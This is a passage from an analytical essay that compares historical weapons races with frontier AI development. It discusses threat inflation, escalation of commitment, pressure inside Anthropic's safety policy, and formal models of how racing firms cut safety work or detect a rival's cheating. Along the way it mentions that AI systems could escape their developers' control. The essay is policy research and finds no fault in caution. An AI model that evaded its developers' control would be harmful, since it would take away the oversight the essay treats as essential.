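Whether this made the four ships unnecessary depends on how large a margin Britain wanted. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, by then the navy minister, announced a standard of 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. Britain needed 15 to meet that standard against nine German ships (1.6 × 9 = 14.4), and it already had 15 that April without any contingent ship. It needed 21 against the 13 German ships of the autumn, and the ships it had ordered up to 1909 came to 16 without the contingent four and 20 with them. By this standard the contingent ships were unnecessary in the spring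 but useful six months later, and they would have been useful even if everyone had believed Tirpitz.

Churchill gave the best case for building the contingent ships, though in 1909 he had been one of two leading cabinet members who argued that four ships were enough. In *The World Crisis*, his history of the First World War, he wrote that the two of them had been right about the numbers, since no secret German dreadnoughts existed, but "absolutely wrong in relation to the deep tides of destiny". Britain went to war in August 1914 with 20 dreadnought battleships in its main fleet, including three of the contingent ships, against Germany's 13.

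This defence is strong, but it relies on a war that nobody could be sure of in 1909. A critic can also reply that such alarms made war more likely because Germans saw them as hostile, and that Germany passed another law to enlarge its fleet in 1912. The naval race was only one of many causes of the war, so the outcome does not prove either side right.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles within about a year of the first ones entering service, and 500 within two or three years. The United States expected to have far fewer by then. Politicians called the difference the "missile gap", and John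 F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

The agencies kept revising their figure for mid-1961:

| When the agencies made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |

The true number was even lower. The Soviet Union had four launchers at its first missile base, Plesetsk, and perhaps two more at its test site.

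The early forecasts were largely estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. American U-2 spy planes had found few signs of missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the country when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960 and the flights over it stopped. Analysts could not tell whether the missiles did not exist or were somewhere the planes had not photographed. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned film of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Further satellites in the summer of 1961 photographed most of the places where analysts still suspected bases.

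National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61, dated 21 September 1961, concluded that the Soviet missile force was small and would not grow markedly in the coming months. The agencies thought that the first Soviet missile had proved too cumbersome to deploy widely and that the Soviets were waiting for a better one. The air force's intelligence chief, whose service was asking for the most American missiles, dissented and put the Soviet force at about 50.

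The Kennedy administration announced within a month of the change that the feared Soviet lead did not exist, whereas Groves had kept the news about Germany from his scientists. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, but the White House then said it had not finished studying the matter. On 21 October, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that America could strike back after a Soviet attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in attacking first.

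American missile forces continued to grow. In March 1961, when the evidence was still unclear, Kennedy had asked for ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for double the capacity to make Minuteman, a new land-based missile. After September the administration did not return to the earlier plans, though it did reject air force requests for several thousand Minutemen. By 1967 the United States had 1,710 missiles: 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titans and 656 on submarines.

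In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara said that American superiority was greater than he had planned and "more than we require". He explained that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but was able to build many more. He had found no evidence that it meant to, but thought it necessary to insure against the possibility. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, but he still defended the decision as reasonable given what he knew at the time.

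This is a serious defence, and later events partly support it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs to America's 1,054. Minutemen in underground silos and Polaris missiles at sea were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on runways, so replacing older weapons with them made both sides less likely to panic. Someone who had never believed in the missile gap could still have wanted many of these missiles.

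But whereas Kennedy had argued in 1960 that the Soviet Union had more missiles, McNamara argued that it could build more. Satellites could disprove Kennedy's claim but not McNamara's, because a large industrial country can always build more missiles. Insurance was a good reason to have some missiles, but it did not by itself justify 1,000. The administration could have kept the extra production capacity and ordered missiles in stages as satellites found new Soviet silos. It would have risked falling behind for a time if the Soviet Union had built faster than America could respond, although the submarines would have remained as a safeguard.

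No one can say how much of the later Soviet build-up would have happened anyway. Soviet leaders had seen the United States expand its forces after announcing that it was ahead, and had backed down over Cuba in 1962 from a position of weakness. They would have had strong motives to build even if McNamara had stopped at 500. Still, anyone who defends a build-up by citing the rival's later one has to allow that the first may have encouraged the second.

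### Missiles with several warheads

By the mid-1960s American planners worried that the Soviet Union might become able to shoot down incoming warheads, and so might attack without fearing retaliation. Satellites had photographed a missile defence system, which NATO called Galosh, being built around Moscow. Another network of sites, known as the Tallinn line, looked as if it might defend against missiles too. To overwhelm these defences with more warheads, the United States turned to the MIRV, or "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle", which allows one missile to send warheads to several different targets.

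The premise was therefore that the Soviet Union would build a large missile defence. That premise weakened in two stages. By the end of the 1960s, most American analysts had concluded that the Tallinn line was meant to shoot down aircraft. On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended areas with 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one area with 100 interceptors, more than the 64 in the Moscow system.

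The facts behind this lapse were public and known to the American government, which had negotiated the treaty with the Senate's approval. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970 on the Minuteman III and in 1971 on the Poseidon, a submarine missile. Deployment was unfinished when the treaty came into force, but the United States went on to complete a force of 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and to fit 31 submarines with 16 Poseidons each, usually with about ten warheads on each missile.

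The two programmes' warhead capacity far exceeded the original need. They came to 550 + (31 × 16) = 1,046 missiles, enough for 1,046 warheads at one per missile. With MIRVs they could carry (550 × 3) + (496 × 10) = 6,610. Even without MIRVs, if the Soviet Union had had 100 perfect interceptors that each destroyed one warhead, 946 American warheads would still have got through, enough to devastate every large Soviet city several times over. A surprise attack would have destroyed some of the missiles first, but the submarines at sea would have survived.

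Supporters of MIRVs replied that the Soviet Union might break the treaty or secretly convert its air defences, and that MIRVs would protect against both. They also argued that extra warheads made up for fewer launchers, since a separate agreement signed on the same day let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missiles while the United States had 1,054. A third argument was that MIRVs had helped to bring about the treaty. Moscow may have accepted limits on missile defence partly because it could see that such a defence would fail against thousands of warheads. If so, giving up MIRVs might have made missile defence attractive again and revived the original premise.

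That last argument would justify keeping the ability to deploy MIRVs more than it would justify deploying thousands of warheads. It also makes a successful treaty a reason to keep the weapon that the treaty seemed to make unnecessary. No change in Soviet defences could then count against MIRVs, because if the defences grew, America would need more warheads to get through them, and if they stayed small, the warheads could be credited with keeping them small.

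Missile defence, the public argument for MIRVs, was probably never the whole reason for them. The political scientist Ted Greenwood found in *Making the MIRV* (1975) that different parts of the government had wanted them for different purposes. MIRVs let the air force cover more targets, including Soviet missile silos, without paying for more missiles, so the treaty changed little for its planners. By the test from the opening section, the programme depended less on the premise about Soviet defences than official speeches suggested, which would explain why so little happened when that premise failed.

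Continuing led to a problem that some people had foreseen. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons, but it did not bind the president, and the first MIRVs entered service two months later. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and soon put them on larger missiles, which could carry more warheads than the American ones. American officials worried for the rest of the decade that these missiles could destroy Minuteman silos in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when deployment began, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully.

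### Two programmes that stopped

Germany is the clearest case of a government reviewing a premise and giving up on a bomb. In June 1942, according to Houghton, German scientists decided that separating uranium was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors that might power ships. Hitler concluded that atomic weapons would come too late for the war and put the money into rockets. The physicist Werner Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about five million marks on nuclear research and 200 or 300 million on rockets. According to Preston, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, had begun to lose confidence when Heisenberg said he would not know how to spend a budget of one million. Preston also describes a separate five-million-mark bomb project under Speer, so Germany may not have given up on the bomb as completely as Houghton suggests, but this project did not come close to a weapon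 either.

Several circumstances made it easier for Germany to stop. The premise had a deadline, because a bomb was worth building only if it would be ready during the war. The scientists who judged the premise knew the project's difficulties first-hand. Germany had spent little and employed few people on the project, and rockets were an obvious alternative use for the money. By November 1944, Groves's project was in almost the opposite position, with huge plants running and a bomb only months away.

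However, Germany never checked the premise about its rival, and Hitler knew nothing of the American and British programmes. A German official who followed Groves's rule would have assumed, unless shown otherwise, that America's best scientists had their government's full support. He would have been right, and would have had a reason to continue. Germany and the United States each made a decision in June 1942 with a false picture of the other. Germany's decision looks better because a German bomb was out of reach, even though its leaders misjudged their rival.

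The American missile defence system is a less clear example because its justification changed twice before the programme ended. In the San Francisco speech, McNamara argued that a defence against a full Soviet attack would fail, then announced a smaller one against China. In 1969 President Nixon changed the system's main purpose to protecting American missile silos. The 1972 treaty limited its size, and by 1975 Soviet MIRVs were making it doubtful that the system could protect even the silos. In October 1975, a day after its only site became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down. Congress could do this because the programme needed new money every year, which gave opponents a regular chance to question whether it was still useful. But they had lost votes for years before this one, and by then the country had already paid to build the site.

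### How far these cases apply to AI companies

These programmes cannot show how often governments ignore a failed premise, because three of the four major cases became famous for badly wrong forecasts, and programmes that governments quietly cancelled after a better estimate attract less attention. Nor do they suggest that China is far behind in AI today. Measurements of the best Chinese models put them two to eight months behind, so the claim that China is close has more support than the missile gap had in 1960. The claims about what the Chinese state wants, and how it would respond to restraint, look more like the premises of 1909 and 1942, when governments inferred a rival's plans from what its factories and scientists could do.

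The largest difference between these weapons programmes and frontier AI development is that AI companies can earn money from customers. The British and American governments had no customers for their battleships and Poseidon missiles, so each programme needed a public reason that would persuade a legislature to pay. An AI company with paying customers and willing investors can continue after its argument about rivals has failed, but the failure could greatly change what governments do for the company, such as exempting it from regulation or speeding up permits for data centres. If a minister grants a favour because a rival is six months behind, the favour depends on that premise even when the company's training run does not.

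AI executives also have less control over information than Groves had. He could control who heard about Strasbourg because he ran both the intelligence and the laboratory. No AI executive can control news about a rival's released models in this way, because thousands of outsiders can test them, though an executive may know things about unreleased models that most staff do not. AI researchers are also freer than Rotblat was to resign and say why, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. They would probably still recognise the reasons for staying that Rotblat listed, especially curiosity about whether what they are building will work.

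AI developers have much less time to check a premise than the Admiralty did. The Admiralty forecast three years ahead and had three years to check its forecast, because a dreadnought took at least two years to build and lay in full view on the slipway. A premise about an AI rival can fail, become true again and fail once more in that time. The weapons cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such a premise needs checking, but a better guide to the conditions under which a decision can still change. It was far easier to leave the contingent ships unordered in July 1909 than to abandon the Manhattan Project in December 1944. Similarly, a company can change course more easily while it is deciding whether to build a data centre than after it has built one and owes money on it.

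Finally, the consequences of unnecessary caution differ. McNamara could call his extra missiles insurance because he thought having too many was merely expensive. Critics disputed this, since the other side built more in reply. The dispute is sharper with advanced AI because many developers believe the system itself could escape their control. Someone who builds a more capable model in case a rival does the same is insuring against one danger by adding to another. Groves assumed the worst about the rival until somebody proved otherwise. That default made more sense for a bomb, because a bomb would not go off by itself.

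## Why do organisations fail to notice that a premise has failed?

The leaders of some of the weapons programmes just described did notice that a premise had failed. Groves knew by the end of 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb, and the Kennedy administration announced that there was no missile gap. Both continued their programmes for other reasons. An organisation that doesn't know its premise has failed needs better information, but one that knows and continues anyway may need someone to question its new reasons.

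An organisation that hasn't noticed a failed premise can look the same from outside as one that has noticed and carried on anyway. Suppose B falls a year behind and A keeps training at full speed. A's internal estimates would be the best evidence of why. If the latest one still puts B four months behind, A has missed the change. If a newer one puts B a year behind, its distribution list shows who knew. If, before B fell behind, A's board papers already gave customer demand as a sufficient reason for training at full speed, A had two reasons all along, but if demand first appears afterwards, A has probably replaced a failed reason. A also skipped six months of safety work because it feared B, so executives who no longer believe in that threat ought to reconsider that work, and whether they do is further evidence. If they have read the new estimate and still cite B in speeches, they have noticed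 the change and are misleading people.

### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists have often explained such persistence by *escalation of commitment*, people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Barry Staw tested the idea in 1976 on 240 students at the University of Illinois, who played the finance chief of a company with two struggling divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, and others read that a different executive had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

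*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 Americans online. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave, on average, to the division chosen earlier.

| Who chose the division, and how it did | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The participant chose it, and it did badly | $13.1m | $8.4m |
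| The participant chose it, and it did well | $9.2m | $11.5m |
| Someone else chose it, and it did badly | $9.4m | $7.0m |
| Someone else chose it, and it did well | $8.4m | $9.0m |

Staw's students gave the most to a division that they had chosen and that had then failed. The later participants gave such a division less than half the money, though they still gave a failing division $1.4 million more if they had picked it themselves. The later results therefore supported the finding that people invest more when they are responsible for the original choice, but not the more striking finding that failure makes them invest more.

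Other studies have given Staw's finding less support. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to whichever division was doing better. But they left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing, which might matter if people become attached to decisions they have had to defend. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986), Singer and Singer had also found no escalation among people responsible for a choice that failed.

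*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most of this research uses imaginary money. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had chosen the investment and when the news meant a financial loss. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the one they had earned. A meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes also found clear evidence that past spending influences decisions, though the size of the effect depends on whether people are deciding to use something they have bought or to put more into an unfinished project.

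Favouring one's own choice can be reasonable, because someone who picks a division presumably thinks it is the better one and may want more than one set of bad results before giving up on it. Managers can also give up too early. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one too soon, and find in experiments with innovation managers that each kind of past mistake has a distinct effect on how managers treat the next project.

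The executives who first decided to race are likely to give up the premise behind that decision more slowly than newcomers would, but there is little reason to expect that bad news will make them race harder. Staw's experiment and its replications do not explain how people miss bad news, because every participant saw the results. In a large organisation, the person who made a decision may never see its results.

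### Secrecy, Szilard and Ellsberg

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) argues that secrecy helped sustain two races that weren't real. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. But in 1939, fearing a German bomb, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, worked on deterring a Soviet missile attack. He read secret studies for seventy hours a week, and didn't join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. Belfield thinks both men helped speed up a dangerous technology because they were wrong about a rival, and that AI researchers could do the same.

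Ellsberg's premise was false almost from the start, because the Soviet Union had decided by 1958 not to build a large missile force. He later wrote that his security clearances had been his "undoing". They gave him access to estimates that looked authoritative because they were secret, and that secrecy kept the estimates from many people who might have found the mistake.

Szilard's case fits less well. Germany did not give up on a wartime bomb until June 1942, almost three years after the letter to Roosevelt, so his fear of a German bomb was reasonable when he acted on it and became unfounded only later. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin.

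Secrecy also explains the atomic bomb case better than the missile gap. Groves kept the German failure from many of his scientists. Belfield says that classifying the corrected missile estimate sustained the myth of a missile gap in the same way, but the government announced the correction within a month, and the build-up continued anyway.

Both men did change their minds. Ellsberg influenced the speech that announced there was no missile gap. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition, signed by 70 scientists, which recalled that the project had begun as a defence against Germany. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, kept it from reaching President Truman. Szilard had noticed that the premise had failed but had no authority to act, so more information would not have helped him.

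Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. The first was that the essay relies on hindsight, because doubts about a German bomb could have been disastrous if Germany had been building one. The second was that governments also underestimate rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not as evidence of which mistake is more common, and that he would like someone to find out. His cases are a good reason to check whether a rival is racing, but they don't show that it probably isn't.

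### Rewards for overestimating a rival

If officials do overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them, incentives may be the reason. Political scientists call the exaggeration of a danger *threat inflation*. Chaim Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), defines it partly as making claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. He argues that control of secret intelligence helped the American government win the debate over Iraq with such claims.

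Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Suppose an analyst at A thinks B will probably need eight months to catch up, with a standard error of four months. If B arrives sooner than she said, her managers will blame her four times as much, for each month of error, as if it arrives later. To keep the expected blame as low as possible, she should report a figure that has only a 1 in 5 chance of being too long:

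8 − (0.84 × 4) ≈ 4.6 months.

A could pause for six months and keep its lead according to her best estimate, but not according to the figure she reports. If her manager takes 4.6 months as a neutral estimate and lowers it in the same way, the board will hear 1.3 months. Planning for a rival that is faster than expected can be wise, but only one person in the chain should make that allowance, and everyone else should know about it.

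The record of the 1950s is consistent with such incentives. American estimates put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, but the Soviet Union built only 93 of its M-4, which could not reach the continental United States. In the missile debate, the air force wanted the most American missiles and gave the highest estimates of Soviet ones, while the army and navy dissented. This doesn't prove that the air force inflated its figures, since officers who honestly feared Soviet missiles would also have asked for more of their own. The army and navy also had budgets to protect.

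AI companies have similar interests. Nvidia gains if officials believe that Huawei can already replace its chips, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, gains from tighter export controls. These interests don't make either company's claims false. A useful test would be to compare what a company tells different audiences. A company asking a government for faster permits or lighter rules has a reason to say that rivals are close, but it may want investors to think they are far behind. If it estimates the same gap at three months in one document and a year in another, the intended audience has influenced at least one of the figures.

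### Why programmes outlast their reasons

Even when everyone accepts that a premise has failed, a programme may continue because it has acquired supporters. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies he studied from 1923 still existed fifty years later. But David Lewis found in 2002 that 62% of the agencies created after 1946 had closed by 1997. Governments do close agencies, and an agency's survival doesn't show that it has lost its purpose.

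A common explanation of why some programmes survive is that the people who would lose jobs or contracts if they ended know who they are and organise, while the taxpayers who would gain hardly notice. The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes offer a rough comparison. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union went on to build the largest in history, partly because it assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Belfield attributes the difference partly to a large Soviet establishment that had a stake in the programme's growth and enough influence to shape what leaders believed about the need for it. If he is right, the people who made the programme hard to stop also kept leaders from seeing that its premise had failed.

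Supporters sometimes create this situation on purpose. A nuclear industry executive once said the trick was to start building plants before opponents knew about them. By the time the opponents challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

Finishing a project can be the right decision even if the claim that justified starting it was false. If a data centre costs $10 billion and the company has already spent $8 billion, it should finish as long as the result will be worth more than the remaining $2 billion. But that calculation doesn't justify ordering another data centre, which would need a premise that is still true.

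A failed premise is easier to miss when another reason for the decision is ready to replace it, as the Soviet threat was for the Alsos mission. Nobody then has to announce that the premise has failed, and people elsewhere may go on relying on it. Suppose developer A stops believing that its rival B is close but continues because of customer demand. A minister who sped up A's permits because of B may never hear that A no longer believes B is close.

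### Pressure and delay at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside an AI company comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and has described, in a personal capacity, working under the old one. If staff had found that a model crossed one of the higher capability thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements.

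Karnofsky was arguing for the new policy, and this account supports his case, but it is more credible because it is awkward for an employee to admit. In November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing is consistent with the pressure having mattered, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic's models had also become much more capable by then.

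The same pressure could affect claims about competitors, because clear evidence of a long lead can now oblige Anthropic to delay. Staff could easily judge the lead to be short or uncertain because, according to Karnofsky, it is very hard to know how well competitors control their risks and often hard to know how capable their unreleased models are.

His account also shows how long a premise can remain unsettled. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still could not show whether the risk was low or high. Throughout that time, someone who said the models were "not known to be dangerous" and someone who said they were "not known to be safe" could both have been right, so neither would have had to change their mind.

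Anthropic was slow to act on a change that Karnofsky had already noticed. He recalls that developers introduced safety frameworks in 2023, when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. Those prospects had faded well before 2026. He began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and Anthropic published it a year later. Part of the difficulty, he says, was that people treated the old policy as a "sacred cow" and any loosening of it as dishonourable. The failed premise had supported caution, so the delay kept a strict promise in place longer. People who want companies to go slowly may welcome that, but the same reluctance to admit a mistake could keep a company racing after its reasons for doing so had failed.

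### Nobody's job

Staff at AI companies have begun to check claims about their own models more systematically than claims about rivals. Anthropic has an officer in charge of its safety policy, and in 2025 it published a report on how its new safeguards met the required standard. Karnofsky noticed that when colleagues proposed weakening one of these safeguards, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. People stopped to think because the claim was written down and someone was responsible for it.

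It may also help if that person did not make the original decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this in a working organisation and found support, under some conditions, for having different people make the first decision and the later ones. At many AI companies the same executives have made both. Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic have led their companies through years of decisions that they defended partly by pointing to rivals.

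Anthropic's policy requires an analysis of competitors in some circumstances, mainly when the company cites competitors to justify imposing a high risk. It does not require anyone to recheck a claim about China that an executive makes in a speech or that a finance team uses to justify an order for chips. Such a claim could stop being true without anyone at the company having a duty to find out.

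## Does better knowledge of rivals make a race safer?

A company that never rechecks its beliefs about rivals could appoint someone to do so and circulate the results. But in some formal models of technology races, more information makes disaster more likely, because rivals who learn that the race is close cut safety work. In other models, openness makes the race safer. The models differ mainly in what rivals learn about each other and whether they can still respond.

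### A race in which the winner sets the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
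- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the two teams are companies A and B, and complete safety takes six months of work. A capability lead of 1 is then a six-month head start, and a lead of 0.5 is a three-month head start. Let *e* be 0.8.

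If both companies know that A leads by Δ, and A chooses safety *s*, B has two options. Letting A win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to B. To win instead, B must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. B therefore lets A win if

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is at least *e*. When the lead is smaller than *e*, B's safety must be Δ less than A's, because if B did more safety work, A could do more too and still win. At these safety levels the two companies tie, and the model counts a tie as a win for A.

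| A's lead | A's safety work | B's safety work | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 months | 0.25 months | 79% |
| 4 months | 5 months | 1 month | 17% |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 1.2 months | 0% |

With a one-month lead, A can't safely do more safety work. If it did three months of it, B could do almost two and still finish first. Winning would be worth about 0.33 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.1. The model assumes that a winner that takes no precautions always causes a disaster, so the percentages are not forecasts.

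### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it has a 1/*n* chance of winning and a win is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*).

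In the other case, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team of capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when *e* is 0.8:

| Range of possible capabilities | No capability known | Only one's own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (µ = 1) | 38% | 63% | 59% |
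| 12 months (µ = 2) | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 24 months (µ = 4) | 0% | 7% | 19% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. But real developers know a good deal about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

Keeping capabilities secret is safer than making them known when they vary widely between teams. If all capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, whereas if teams know only their own, it comes from weak winners. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When the range of capabilities is already wide, doubling it roughly halves the chance that two teams are close, but cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter.

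Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, except when µ and *e* are low, as in the first row of the table. The number of teams matters too. With five teams and a 12-month range, the three chances become 50%, 60% and 60%, so secrecy between rivals makes almost no difference.

### Adding luck

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

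exp(*mkᵢ*) / (exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)).

*m* is the race's decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

In their main example, with *e* at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, revealing all capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Luck reduces the reward for cutting corners, especially when both sides know the race is close, because without luck a tiny advantage would decide it. Secrecy may help little even in very decisive races. For the same values of *e* and µ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster with or without secrecy.

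In both models, enmity makes a race more dangerous, a known close race is especially risky, and teams that don't know even their own capabilities take the fewest risks. The models differ on whether rivals should know about each other because their assumptions about luck differ.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, which describes much of today's work on larger models. They also treat confident forecasts as a sign that people believe a race is decisive. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending on the bomb. But if confidence alone makes people cut corners, exaggerated forecasts of AI progress can make a race more dangerous even when its outcome depends largely on luck.

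Their historical cases give the model mixed support. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American missile build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the build-up continued after satellites revealed this in 1961, so disclosure would probably have had to come before Kennedy's orders. Sputnik fits the model better, because a public Soviet success showed Washington that it had underestimated its rival, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project.

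Both models initially assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits AI poorly, since a company in second place can also lose control of its model. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, teams that know neither their own nor their rivals' capabilities do up to 45% less safety work when *e* is 0.9, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. In their simulations, this change also raises risk when rivals know each other's capabilities.

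A large lead may not be reassuring either, because a desperate laggard may have little to lose by taking the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

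### When rivals can respond to each other

So far each team has chosen its precautions once. Real companies can also use information about each other to change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. Each firm can keep to speed *g* as long as the other does, and race if it sees the other go faster.

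A firm that cheats gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react, where *L* is how long its internal progress stays hidden. If *g* is 0.5 and models stay hidden for six months, that lead is three months of full-speed progress. Faster detection makes cheating less attractive, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside each firm.

Detecting cheating faster helps only at intermediate levels of danger. If disaster is unlikely enough, the firms race no matter how quickly they would detect cheating, and if it is likely enough, fear of disaster can restrain them however long detection takes. Between these extremes, restraint works only if the delay in detection stays below some maximum. Using values from one of their examples and a rate of disaster that is constant over time, cutting that rate by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, shortens the maximum delay by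 about 86%. Firms that think the danger is modest therefore need to detect cheating much faster to restrain each other.

Faster news can also do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm can stop for good, but its rival hears of this only after a delay, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. In one worked example, the average delay then has these effects:

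- With a delay of three time units, willing firms can stop together, though racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.
- With a delay of one unit, each firm prefers to continue until it hears that the other has stopped. Neither stops, and disaster is certain.
- With a delay of half a unit, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon.

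In this example, the harmful middle range disappears once each firm thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that the other is willing. The result is a reason for caution about partial transparency between rivals who deeply distrust each other, but a weak argument against transparency in general.

A laboratory can also reveal its progress unintentionally. Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University, studies this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). When a laboratory publishes evidence of a dangerous capability, defenders can prepare, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Advanced laboratories lose the most when rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often.

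Rewarding laboratories for reporting dangers does not solve the problem. Over part of the model's range, doubling the total reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the number of accelerations quadruples. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce the chance that a public warning has this effect. Haotian Ding also finds that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward is the protection they bring. A laboratory that fears an accident would then warn only when that protection outweighs the added risk from provoking its rival.

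These models suggest that knowing a rival's position in the race has a different effect from knowing its conduct. A may be tempted to cut corners if it learns that B is one month behind, but finding out promptly whether B has kept to an agreed pace gives A a reason to keep to it too.

### Inspection can expose the side that allows it

A rival may have to let others inspect its facilities to prove that it is holding back. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when doing so would save both sides money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because states could admit inspectors.

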